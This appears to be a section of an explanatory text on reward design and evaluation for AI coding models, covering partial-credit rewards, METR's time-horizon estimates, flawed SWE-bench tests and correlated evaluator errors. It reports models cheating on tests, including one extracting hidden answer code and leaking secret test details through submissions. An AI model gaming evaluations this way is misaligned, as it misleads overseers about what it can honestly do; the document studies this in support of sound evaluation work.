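Suppose a code change has to meet six independent criteria and the policy meets each one 52% of the time. Only 2% of its changes meet all six. With a single yes-or-no reward for meeting all six, about 73% of groups contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the reward is the share of criteria met, the changes in a group almost never all get the same reward, and the reward variance is about twice as high (0.042 instead of 0.019).

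The comparison reverses once the policy improves. When half of its changes meet all six criteria, the yes-or-no reward has a variance of 0.25, while the share of criteria met has a variance of only 0.016. Partial credit therefore helps most on tasks the policy usually fails. Developers should not increase variance for its own sake, because random verifier errors also make scores vary.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

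The result of even a careful test can depend on how success is defined. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

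| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates are based on the same model behaviour, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get past the scorer. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

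How an evaluator counts cheating can also change which model appears better. Suppose model A solves 55 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 5, while model B solves 45 honestly and cheats on 30. A leads by 55% to 45% if cheating counts as failure. B leads by 75% to 60% if it counts as success, and by 64% to 58% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Real models can differ this much in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

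### Tests that reject correct code

Success can also be defined too strictly. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. It chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

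- 35.5% had tests that required particular details of implementation;
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the problem description did not mention;
- 5.1% had other flaws.

One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. The policy isn't given the required name, just as the verifier isn't given the information about the freeze.

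A model can still pass if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Higher scores therefore partly reflected what a model had seen in training.

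The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because they were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Besides rejecting some correct patches, the benchmark also accepts some wrong ones, as an earlier section described.

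OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

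### Why training and evaluation need different measures

If developers had trained a policy on those tests, it would have learned to guess the names that maintainers chose, and evaluating it on the same tests would have made the guessing look like progress. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job and that researchers in the two areas should learn from each other. But he also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

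A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a verifier's score is the output's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Outputs that score 10 points above average are then only 5 points better on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Now suppose a second measure is as noisy as the first, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. On the same outputs, it will show an average gain of

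10 × (1 + ρ)/2

If the errors are unrelated, the second measure shows the true gain of 5 points. If ρ is 0.6, it shows 8, and if its errors are all the same, it shows the full 10. An evaluation is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward. The exploitation rate, for example, uses a panel that took no part in training.

Another language model may not be a very independent evaluator. Gehrmann had several models judge whether a summary was supported by its source article. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 73.9% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%. If their errors were unrelated, the two models would have agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

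Evaluators can differ more from the training verifier if they use evidence it never had. For the code reviews, developers could reward the policy for keeping null checks and writing tests, then evaluate it by running the billing job and asking maintainers whether they would merge a sample of its changes. The maintainers can use what they know about freezes, because no reward model has to learn from their verdicts. They should record when they reject a change because of a freeze, so developers don't assume the code was bad. A few hundred slow, expensive reviews may be enough for an evaluation, though they are far too few to supply a reward throughout training.

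The separation weakens each time developers use the results to choose a checkpoint or revise the checklist, so they should hold back some tasks and reviewers until they have made all their other choices.
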